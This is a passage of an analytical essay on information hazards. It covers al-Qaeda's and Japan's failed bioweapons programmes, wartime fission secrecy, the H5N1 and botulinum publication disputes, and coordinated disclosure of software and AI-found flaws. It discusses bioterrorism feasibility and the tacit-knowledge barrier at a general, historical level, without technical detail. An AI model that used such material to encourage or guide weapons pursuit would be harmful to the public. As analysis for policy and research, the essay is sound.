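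Nobody knows which warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind. A common guess is a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda was interested earlier. Former CIA director George Tenet traced its interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for such weapons. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention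 in Afghanistan* gives al-Qaeda's stalled nuclear efforts as another possible reason for its turn to biology around 1999.

These accounts are compatible with the message if al-Qaeda already wanted terrible weapons and the warnings influenced which kind it pursued. Lewis and colleagues make the stronger claim that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. The message supports that reading, but the committee's existence makes it unlikely that the warnings were the whole cause.

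The programme failed. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri recruited, could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained of too little money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree in science and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had estimated, but their estimates had been very low.

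Atanda and colleagues give a more alarming account, in which al-Zawahiri began in 2001, replicated methods from scientific journals and equipped a laboratory "guided entirely by this open literature". The message does not support this. In 1999 al-Zawahiri was still asking Atif to find someone who could obtain the articles. He had learned from reading that he needed someone who knew more than he did, and he thought that hiring a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest course.

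The claim in these warnings that people could make the weapons simply, from easily available materials, was largely false. Governments with large teams of experts had struggled to do it. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the most-cited example of an attention hazard is partly an example of the danger of exaggeration. Al-Zawahiri would have learned from an accurate warning that the weapons could be terrible and that he would probably fail to make one.

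Al-Qaeda might well have sought biological weapons without the warnings, since Aum Shinrikyo's attack was world news and bin Laden was looking for weapons of every kind. The warnings most likely led it to start a small, unsuccessful programme somewhat sooner. The programme might have been more dangerous with a better-connected recruit or a few more years in Afghanistan.

### The Geneva Protocol and Japan

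The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues state that when the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons, they showed Japan that they thought the weapons useful, which inspired Japan to develop its own. This is plausible, since diplomats seldom ban a weapon that nobody could use.

The evidence is weaker than that statement suggests. The Japanese programme existed largely because of one army doctor, Ishii Shiro. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) says only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii that Japan needed biological weapons. Tsuneishi is a leading historian of the programme, and his caution suggests that he had found no document from the 1920s in which Ishii gave this reason.

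Ishii had plenty of other sources for the idea. German agents had tried to infect the Allies' horses and mules during the First World War, and France had begun studying biological weapons by 1922, three years before the Protocol. Ishii spent two years visiting research facilities in Europe and America before setting up a laboratory in Tokyo in 1932. After Japan seized Manchuria, he could experiment on prisoners there out of sight, with money and protection from an army increasingly run by extremists. By the end of 1939 his network employed 10,045 people. The Protocol might have given him a useful argument when he lobbied his superiors, but it cannot explain why his programme grew so large.

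The Protocol also seems to have restrained France, which ratified it in 1926 and did comparatively little research on biological weapons from 1927 to 1934. A fair estimate of the treaty's effect would include this restraint as well as any encouragement it gave Japan. It would also compare what each country did with what it would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

Rumours about rivals probably did more than the treaty to spread such programmes. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published allegations that Germany had tested the spread of bacteria in the London and Paris underground railways. The British government responded by asking bacteriologists to assess the threat, and set up a committee on it two years later. French scientists ran their own tests in the Paris Metro. Germany's actual effort was small and disorganised, so here, as with al-Qaeda, an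 exaggerated account of the danger helped encourage interest in biological weapons.

Ishii's programme failed as a military project. An attack on the Chinese city of Ningbo in October 1940 killed 106 people, which Tsuneishi considers a poor result for the risk the bomber crews took. A few months later Ishii told a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". In 1942 Japanese troops overran an area their own side had contaminated. According to a captured Japanese medic, more than 10,000 of them fell ill and more than 1,700 died. The army's general staff then lost confidence in the weapons.

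Ishii's researchers had nevertheless killed at least 850 prisoners in experiments by July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 deaths at the main site by the end of the war. If an idea persuades someone to try to build a weapon, people may die in the attempt even if the weapon never works.

### Warnings about AI and the founding of OpenAI

Critics of public warnings about AI often say that the warnings helped to create OpenAI. Transformer reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was part of the motivation and that writing of this kind inspired Sam Altman to found the company, but it gives no evidence for either claim. There is some evidence in what Altman wrote at the time. In a February 2015 blog post, he recommended Bostrom's book and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that if people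 were going to develop such AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk, who had also publicly recommended the book, became a co-founder when OpenAI launched in December 2015.

These statements show that at least two founders took the warnings seriously and linked them to the case for a new laboratory. They cannot show how much the warnings mattered compared with more ordinary motives, such as ambition, scientific curiosity and rivalry with Google. Founders also have reason to emphasize a wish to protect humanity over a wish to beat Google, because it is more flattering.

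*Superintelligence* contains no recipe for building AI, so it saved nobody any time searching. Its readers took from it a sense of the stakes. Someone who becomes convinced that a technology will decide humanity's future may conclude that nobody should build it, or that the right people should build it first. Al-Zawahiri wanted to do harm and saw an opportunity in his enemy's fear, whereas OpenAI's founders shared the fear, and it gave them a reason to join the race. Keeping dangerous details secret would have made no difference to their decision.

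Without *Superintelligence*, others would still have raced to build advanced AI. Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory with that aim, in January 2014, months before the book appeared. Researchers already knew that neural networks were improving quickly, and computing power was getting cheaper. Some well-funded competitor to Google would probably have emerged, but it might have done so later or attracted fewer of the best researchers than OpenAI did. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 greatly sped up commercial competition. The warnings may therefore have brought that competition forward, though nobody has a sound way to estimate by how much. People also disagree about whether OpenAI's founding made a catastrophe more likely, since its founders intended to make one less likely.

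### What the physicists' silence hid

The obvious way to avoid spreading dangerous information is to keep it secret, as physicists tried to do at the start of the Second World War. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in January 1939 he learned in New York that chemists in Germany had split uranium. He wanted to keep further results from the Nazis, but many colleagues disliked the idea. According to Spencer Weart's history in Physics Today (1976), even scientists with a strong sense of responsibility for their discoveries traditionally thought that secrecy would corrupt science by preventing open criticism.

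That spring Szilard's group enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in an attempt to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused. According to the US government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, he apparently refused because *Physical Review* had published a letter that one of the Americans sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication then continued freely for about another year.

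A second attempt worked better. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published about uranium fission. Authors still withheld their papers voluntarily, and the journals held them until the war ended. The editor of *Physical Review* released 18 of them in March 1946 (APS News, 2024). Two were about element 94, now called plutonium, which fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

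The most valuable result the physicists withheld may have been a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. The reactor they were planning needed a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that very pure graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Graphite was also cheap. Fermi's colleagues persuaded him not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, probably with impure graphite, and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in occupied Norway.

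In the search model's terms, Bothe had tested the route that worked and wrongly ruled it out. An attacker who makes this mistake can test the other 19 routes and never succeed. Fermi would have shown the Germans their error by publishing. Silence can therefore do more than delay an opponent, because it can leave a mistake uncorrected indefinitely.

It is less clear that the silence denied Germany a bomb. Some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army decided that purifying graphite would cost too much. In 1942 Germany decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb. With Fermi's figure it might have had a working reactor before the end of the war, but to produce a weapon it would still have had to build enormous factories under heavy bombing.

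### What the silence gave away

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in *Physical Review* that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. The discovery was important, but nobody in America responded in print. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, attributes this to official caution about revealing American interest in a bomb. A simpler explanation is that many of the physicists best able to reply were moving into secret work.

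Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for responses to the paper. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

An inference like Flerov's is stronger when such silence is unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret bomb project. A project would certainly make the physicists go quiet. Without one, there is a 5 per cent chance that they would all go quiet for some other reason. If the observer finds silence, the probability of a project rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 per cent. If the chance of silence without a project were 50 per cent instead, the same silence would raise the probability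 only to about 18 per cent.

The silence about fission was easy to notice because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939. Flerov would have learned much less from a similar gap in an obscure field. Secrecy therefore reveals least when it starts before outsiders are paying attention, or when researchers in the field routinely withhold some of their work. Both conditions are hard to meet in a science that normally publishes everything.

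Flerov probably had less influence than the story suggests. In the autumn of 1941, months before he visited the library, Soviet spies told Moscow about British research on a bomb. In September 1942, the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume. Flerov's letter may have encouraged the government to take the spies' reports seriously, but those reports came first and were more detailed. The episode is good evidence that an expert can detect a secret project from missing papers, but it does little to show that Flerov's discovery sped up the Soviet bomb.

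The physicists' decision not to publish kept the figure for graphite from Germany, but it also led Flerov to infer that the Americans had something to hide. Secrecy was still worthwhile for the Americans in 1940, because the general idea it gave away was already known to anyone who had read the papers of 1939.

### The sceptics' case

People have discussed biological terrorism in public for decades, in films, newspapers and official reports, and very few terrorists have tried it. If public discussion were a strong cause of attacks, we would expect more of them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, the deadliest recent case in the United States. An expert like that would not have needed public discussion to make him aware of the danger.

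This argument is weaker than it looks because mass-casualty attacks are rare. If 25 years pass without one, the annual chance of an attack could still have been as high as 11 per cent, because at that level of risk about one 25-year period in 20 would have no attacks. Public discussion could therefore have doubled a small risk without anyone being able to tell from the record.

Sceptics also point to the practical difficulty of making biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had ample money and equipment, and tax exemptions and legal protections for religious groups sheltered it from the Japanese authorities. It still failed to make an effective biological weapon, and killed people with nerve gas instead. The Combating Terrorism Center found that the manuals jihadists shared online hardly covered biological agents and gave useless instructions for making toxins. Even the American and Soviet programmes,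 with large teams of specialists, had to abandon some lines of research.

Some sceptics conclude that honest accounts deter attackers. A would-be attacker who read about Ishii or Aum Shinrikyo would learn that people with far more money had failed, and might choose another method. Al-Zawahiri's message gives this view some support, since he was attracted by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. But a full account of a failure includes its causes, from which the next attacker can learn what to fix. A general history is therefore more likely to deter than a technical one. Such deterrence also works only on attackers who want many deaths. The 2001 anthrax letters killed few people but caused enormous disruption, which might encourage someone who wanted that result.

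Attacks may therefore be few because public discussion hardly affects terrorists' choices, or because it attracts some of them to weapons they then fail to make. Al-Qaeda's programme fits the second explanation. If that is the usual pattern, public discussion has been safe because the weapons were hard to make, and anything that made them easier to make would also make discussion more dangerous.

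### Whether laboratory skill still protects

In 2026 biosecurity specialists were arguing about whether discussing a danger makes it worse. Much of the reassurance about biological terrorism rests on the idea that it requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. On this view, someone with complete written instructions would still fail for lack of practice.

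In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published that October by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues argue that this protection is weak. They think the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure or recognise common mistakes in weeks to months. They also estimate that adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest way to misuse biology does not require it.

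The evidence that basic skills are common is strong. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition to engineer organisms. It is less clear what this implies, because most of those students had teachers, working laboratories and no need to hide. The estimates of learning times also rest on the judgement of scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, who may have forgotten how hard the skills were to learn.

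A substantial literature supports the opposing view, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Its supporters put more weight on knowledge that a team holds together and no single member could supply. The Combating Terrorism Center likewise argues that producing and spreading anthrax takes several kinds of specialist, and that small, isolated groups are much less likely to assemble them.

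Past cases give each side some support. Al-Qaeda's programme stalled because Rauf, a trained microbiologist, could not obtain the right material, not because he lacked basic laboratory skills. This supports the claim by Jia and colleagues that inexperience is a poor safeguard. Aum Shinrikyo did carry out a release, but it had acquired a harmless strain and prepared it badly. These mistakes look like failures of judgement, the kind of skill that both sides agree is hard to acquire.

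The main disagreement is over whether the simplest dangerous route needs only basic skills. Biologists cannot settle this in public, because proving it would mean describing the route. Neither side can show its best evidence, so readers outside a small circle of specialists must decide whether to trust them without seeing it. The question has become more pressing because AI systems can coach beginners, and researchers in 2026 tested how much that coaching helps.

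SecureBio's article may itself be an attention hazard. Its conclusion, that inexperience offers little protection, resembles the message that al-Zawahiri said had drawn him to biological weapons. The authors presumably judged that policymakers who rely on attackers' inexperience will neglect other defences, such as checks on DNA orders, and that correcting them is worth the risk of encouraging someone. They may be right, particularly since newspapers had already covered the subject widely that year. But if inexperience does offer little protection, such warnings are also more dangerous than in 1999, because more of the people they attract could succeed.

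### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for data hazards. In the graphite case, historians know which figure one side withheld and what mistake the other side made without it, although the effect on the outcome of the war remains doubtful. For attention hazards, one good document shows that warnings can influence what a terrorist group tries, but no known case shows that a public warning gave terrorists a working biological weapon. The evidence for idea hazards is mixed. The story about the Geneva Protocol is close to hearsay, while Altman's statements make a link between the warnings and OpenAI likely. Flerov's visit to the library shows that silence can reveal a secret, although spies had already revealed the one he inferred.

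This record probably understates the danger somewhat, because attackers rarely write down what inspired them. Al-Zawahiri's message survived only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it. Still, the record supports withholding specific technical results much more strongly than it supports avoiding the subject. Those who want experts to stop discussing a danger even in general terms have to argue that the practical obstacles are disappearing, and specialists still disagree about whether they are.

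## Weighing the benefit and harm of a disclosure

A result that would help an attacker may help defenders even more. Fermi's measurement of graphite protected nobody, so the Americans gave up little safety by withholding it, but a browser's maker can fix a security flaw only after learning about it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, define the offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge as how much it helps people who want to do harm compared with people who want to prevent it. This measure leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as new medicines, so a disclosure that makes the world slightly less safe may still be worth making.

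### What decides the balance

Whether a disclosure does more good than harm depends mainly on what it changes, who can use it, how quickly defences can follow, and whether anyone can undo it.

The effect of a disclosure depends on what defenders already know, as well as on what attackers already know. If the company that has to fix a problem already knows about it, publishing the problem may help attackers without helping the company. A warning is also redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

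Shevlane and Dafoe think that when researchers estimate what difference publishing would make, they should ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same result. If every group publishes because it expects another group to, all of them publish, even if all would have preferred that nobody did. They suggest that researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a journal or a funder, which can set a rule for many people. It is less convincing for a lone researcher whose rivals are certain to publish next month, because that researcher's silence would protect people for only a month.

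Publication helps some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that publication raises a novice's chance of using a dangerous result from 0 to 2 per cent, a trained graduate's from 5 to 50 per cent, and a government laboratory's from 85 to 95 per cent. The graduate gains the most. Who falls in this zone also depends on what researchers release. People need less skill to use finished code than to apply a scientific insight, and a trained AI model helps people who could not afford to train one.

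Most weapons require several pieces of knowledge, and Lewis and colleagues argue that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be a general technique or a practical skill rather than the experimental result that alarms people. A piece matters less while many others are missing. Lewis and colleagues also warn that information can become more dangerous when a technique it depends on gets cheaper.

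Defenders benefit from a disclosure only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an effective defence exists, how many more people would work on one, and how difficult or expensive it would be to spread. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, whereas someone has to replace faulty locks building by building. Some knowledge is useless for defence, such as a design for enriching uranium, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

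Finally, waiting has some value when the danger is uncertain, because a secret result can still be published later but publication cannot be undone. Even an unpublished manuscript is almost impossible to contain, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. But a late attempt to suppress a result can draw attention to it, as the ban on *Spycatcher* did.

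Lewis and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that researchers and funders should predict, before work begins, whether it is likely to produce hazardous information. They also recommend considering how much the information would help both well-meaning and hostile people, and disclosing it in whatever way puts hostile people at the greatest disadvantage. Three episodes in biology show how hard this advice is to follow.

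### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a paper reporting that a mousepox virus they had genetically altered killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and a similar change might have allowed smallpox to overcome the human vaccine. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the case made policymakers aware of the dual-use problem in biology.

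The Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger society. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs by showing that a vaccine might not be enough.

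Other scientists at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable. If they were right, secrecy would have kept little from a skilled attacker, who could have worked out the idea from earlier research. The original team could also have considered the danger before starting, when it could still choose a different experiment. But the team was badly placed to judge the danger because, as Holtcamp points out, neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox.

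Lewis and colleagues think disclosure needed a strong justification here, because the worst outcome, a deliberate release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, could have threatened civilisation. Publishing may still have been right, depending on whether an accidental repetition was more likely than a deliberate one, but nobody had good evidence on how likely either was.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. The true death rate may be lower because mild cases often go uncounted, though *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a long dispute about this. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, produced versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins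 for humans.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but withhold details that would let someone repeat the work. It reasoned that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". The journals had no legal duty to comply but agreed, and *Science* made its agreement conditional on a government plan for giving the details to scientists who needed them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also paused their experiments, at first for 60 days and eventually for a year.

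The plan never came. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to create one. Part of the obstacle was a 1985 American policy, which *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes as allowing open publication or official classification and "nothing in between". Classification made little sense for work that scientists had already done in ordinary laboratories.

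In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The next month the board considered revised papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing one in full and 12 to 6 to support the other, as Epstein recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Its members had come to think the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed. Both papers appeared in full that year. The affair's lasting effect was on oversight, because it showed that the United States had no general policy for such experiments.

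Opponents of publication thought the genetic details would make a harmful strain much easier to create, while supporters thought they would help health officials recognise a natural strain that was starting to change in dangerous ways. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as a second adversary, which benefits from secrecy because it hampers surveillance. This argument applies only to viruses that could plausibly arise naturally. Epstein explains that studying a pathogen nature would probably never produce has little protective value, because the research itself would be the most likely source of an outbreak.

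Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board met, so redaction could no longer hide the idea. It could still have kept the details from people who could follow instructions but not design the experiment. Nobody tried the version the board wanted, in which vetted scientists would have received the details withheld from the public, so the outcome does not show that redaction was a mistake.

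### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, which they had found in a sick child. They published two papers but withheld the toxin's DNA sequence. According to The Scientist's *Secret Botulism Paper Published*, this was the first time anyone had left a sequence out of such a paper. The journal accepted the omission because no antitoxin seemed to work against the new type.

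Withholding the sequence kept it from attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed an antitoxin. When other laboratories received the strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that existing antitoxins worked against it. KRCU Public Radio (2014) reported that scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had confirmed this in mice by December 2014, and that the United States already had a stockpile of the antitoxin. However, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that existing treatments neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than they neutralise standard toxins.

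The main reason for secrecy was therefore mostly wrong, and secrecy delayed the discovery of the mistake. Lewis and colleagues also judge that at least limited disclosure was the better choice, because the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe. The researchers could have immediately given the strain to a few qualified laboratories while withholding the sequence from the public. Their caution did have one advantage over publication, since they could correct it later.

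### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a small team discovers a flaw in a widely used system. The team can fix the flaw alone, share it with vetted defenders who will help, or publish it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Who knows about the flaw | Chance of exploitation each year | Years until fixed | Total chance of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small team | 1% | 4 | 3.9% |
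| Vetted defenders | 1.5% | 2 | 3.0% |
| Everyone | 5% | 1 | 5.0% |

If the team keeps the flaw to itself, the chance that someone exploits it during the four years is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. Publication is worse, even though it produces a fix three years sooner, because it makes the flaw five times as dangerous in the meantime. Sharing it with vetted defenders is best because it halves the time to a fix while adding only half a percentage point to the yearly risk.

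These rankings depend on how long a fix takes. If the small team needed more than about 5.1 years, the total risk under secrecy would exceed 5 per cent and publication would be safer. Sharing with defenders is better than secrecy only while its yearly risk stays below about 2 per cent, and leaks from the group could easily push the risk above that.

If a flaw cannot be fixed, disclosing it only adds risk. The chance that someone exploits it over 20 years would be about 18 per cent if it were kept secret, 26 per cent if vetted defenders knew about it, and 64 per cent if everyone did.

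The example simplifies by assuming that an attack would do equal damage in every case and that a fix protects everyone as soon as it exists. Publication may lead people to take precautions before a fix arrives, which would strengthen the case for publishing, while slow installation of the fix would weaken it.

### Why computer security came to favour disclosure

People who look for flaws in software mostly practise coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, according to *SoK* (2026), a review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues of how AI is affecting the search for flaws.

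Shevlane and Dafoe explain why openness suits software. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less than it would for a difficult scientific discovery. In the example, this means that publication leads to a fix in months rather than years.

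The deadline also makes it harder for a company to ignore a report. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws and publishes them after a deadline, reported 376 between 2019 and 2021, and companies had fixed 351 of them by February 2022. The deadline may not be the only reason for this, because Project Zero checks its reports carefully and companies take them seriously.

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days used to carry little risk. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4 per cent.

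These habits do not transfer well even to locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The researcher himself acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, so the owners learned of a danger they could remove only with great difficulty.

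### Shorter deadlines for software

In November 2026 Project Zero decided to shorten the time between reporting a flaw to a company and publishing it. The wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, normally whether or not the company has fixed the flaw (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). One reason is that AI tools have made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. Another is that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for systems that are slow to repair, such as critical infrastructure.

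Withholding the details may no longer be enough either. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone whose AI agents found a flaw even though he knew only roughly what it involved. A rumour that would once have been an idea hazard now leads quickly to the details.

Separate groups have already found the same flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, which two security companies found independently in 2026. PHP's maintainers and outside companies prepared protections before the details became public. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties found the same PHP flaw within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

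If rediscovery adds two percentage points to the yearly risk in every row of the illustrative example, the total risk rises to 11.5 per cent for the small team, 6.9 per cent for vetted defenders and 7.0 per cent for publication. Secrecy goes from second best to clearly worst, and publication becomes almost as safe as sharing with vetted defenders.

Public records do not yet confirm that attackers have become faster. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws that attackers soon exploited, the median time from disclosure to listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. They also found that the median time to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, another programme that passes reports to companies, was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

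This suggests that a 30-day deadline would expose many flaws before companies had fixed them. Companies may take this long partly because the programme gives them 120 days, and Google's Chrome browser team already fixes flaws reported by outsiders in about 40 days. Companies told Project Zero that a sudden change would hurt users and that firms unable to meet the deadline might stop trying, so Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages.

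### Why biology may differ

Biological vulnerabilities cannot be patched the way software can. After someone discloses a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may need years to develop a vaccine, test it and persuade people to take it. Sometimes they fail, and there is still no vaccine against HIV. Few people can work on such a defence, so publication brings fewer helpers than it does in software. Biology can therefore resemble the version of the example in which no fix is possible and every additional reader adds risk.

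Some biological defences do work more like software fixes. Companies that make DNA to order can quietly add a newly discovered dangerous sequence to the list they check orders against. Other defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work without anyone disclosing a particular threat.

The fields therefore differ only in degree. Defenders gain a great deal from quick access when existing treatments might work, as with botulinum toxin H, and may need only a few tests. If a disclosure would reveal how to defeat the only available vaccine, defenders face years of work while attackers can start at once.

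### Where AI findings fall

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the debate over whether OpenAI should have delayed the release of GPT-2, an early model that could write convincing text. They noticed that both sides were borrowing ideas from computer security, and they doubted that those ideas fitted AI. Misuse of AI often exploits a social habit rather than a software flaw. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

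Software that detects AI-generated material is only a partial defense, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. It may also be impractical, since detecting fake voices could require monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

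The benefit and harm of disclosure vary across AI research. If someone finds a way to make a company's chatbot misbehave, the company can usually change the chatbot for all its users, so coordinated disclosure works well. It works badly for a model people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot change their copies. A cheaper method of training powerful models is more like knowledge of how to enrich uranium, because it contains no flaw for a defender to fix.

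The developer of an AI model that finds flaws in other software must also decide whether to release the model itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses this choice as a game between attackers and defenders. Both sides get the new model if the developer releases it publicly, and both are left with the old one if the developer withholds it. If defenders get the new model first, they can use it to search for flaws while attackers still have the old one.

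Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 American participants with Chinese technology firms, which were not eligible. The participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, partly because the number disclosed rose while the number exploited did not change. This is still encouraging because the extra disclosures could have led to more attacks and apparently did not.

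The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the participants and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Early access also protected only some people's software. Independent researchers and firms in China and Russia could not obtain the model. A head start is also short, since Lbath and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download match the best restricted ones on security tests after about eight months.

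Defenders can also receive more findings than they can handle. Using a model of a company's computer network, *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) shows that finding flaws faster can reduce security once the backlog grows. Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026 outside maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly. Reports of unfixed flaws do no harm while they stay secret, but a short deadline would make them public. Openness about AI findings therefore does more good than harm only where someone has the time and means to act on them.

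### The costs of sharing and of silence

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write for people in effective altruism who work on biological risks. They complain that calling something an "info hazard" can end a discussion even when the information is already public. They think people should list the downsides of secrecy alongside those of sharing. The table is based on their lists.

| Costs of sharing | Costs of not sharing |
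|---|---|
| Hostile people gain an idea or details that they lacked | Defenders lack what they need to build countermeasures |
| Careless people try something without the right precautions | Other researchers repeat dangerous work without knowing the danger |
| New technology makes old information more dangerous | Outsiders cannot notice a mistake or object to a risky project |
| A poor presentation leads people to dismiss a real danger | Politicians do not pay for defences against a danger they have not heard of |

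Crawford and colleagues give examples of both hazardous and beneficial disclosures. Scientists published the genomes of some dangerous viruses before anyone could easily build a virus from its sequence, and the information became more hazardous as the technology improved. In 1972, a graduate student told people outside her laboratory about its plan for an experiment with a virus that causes tumours in small animals. Her disclosure allowed one of them to warn her supervisor about dangers that the laboratory had not fully considered.

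The harm done by publishing is easier to see than the harm done by secrecy. If an attacker uses a published paper, investigators may trace the attack to it and blame the author. If a defence arrives late because someone kept a result secret, the people who die will seldom know that secrecy caused the delay. Cautious specialists should therefore be suspicious of their own preference for silence. Academic scientists mostly have the opposite incentive, because they earn recognition by publishing.

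### When the inputs are guesses

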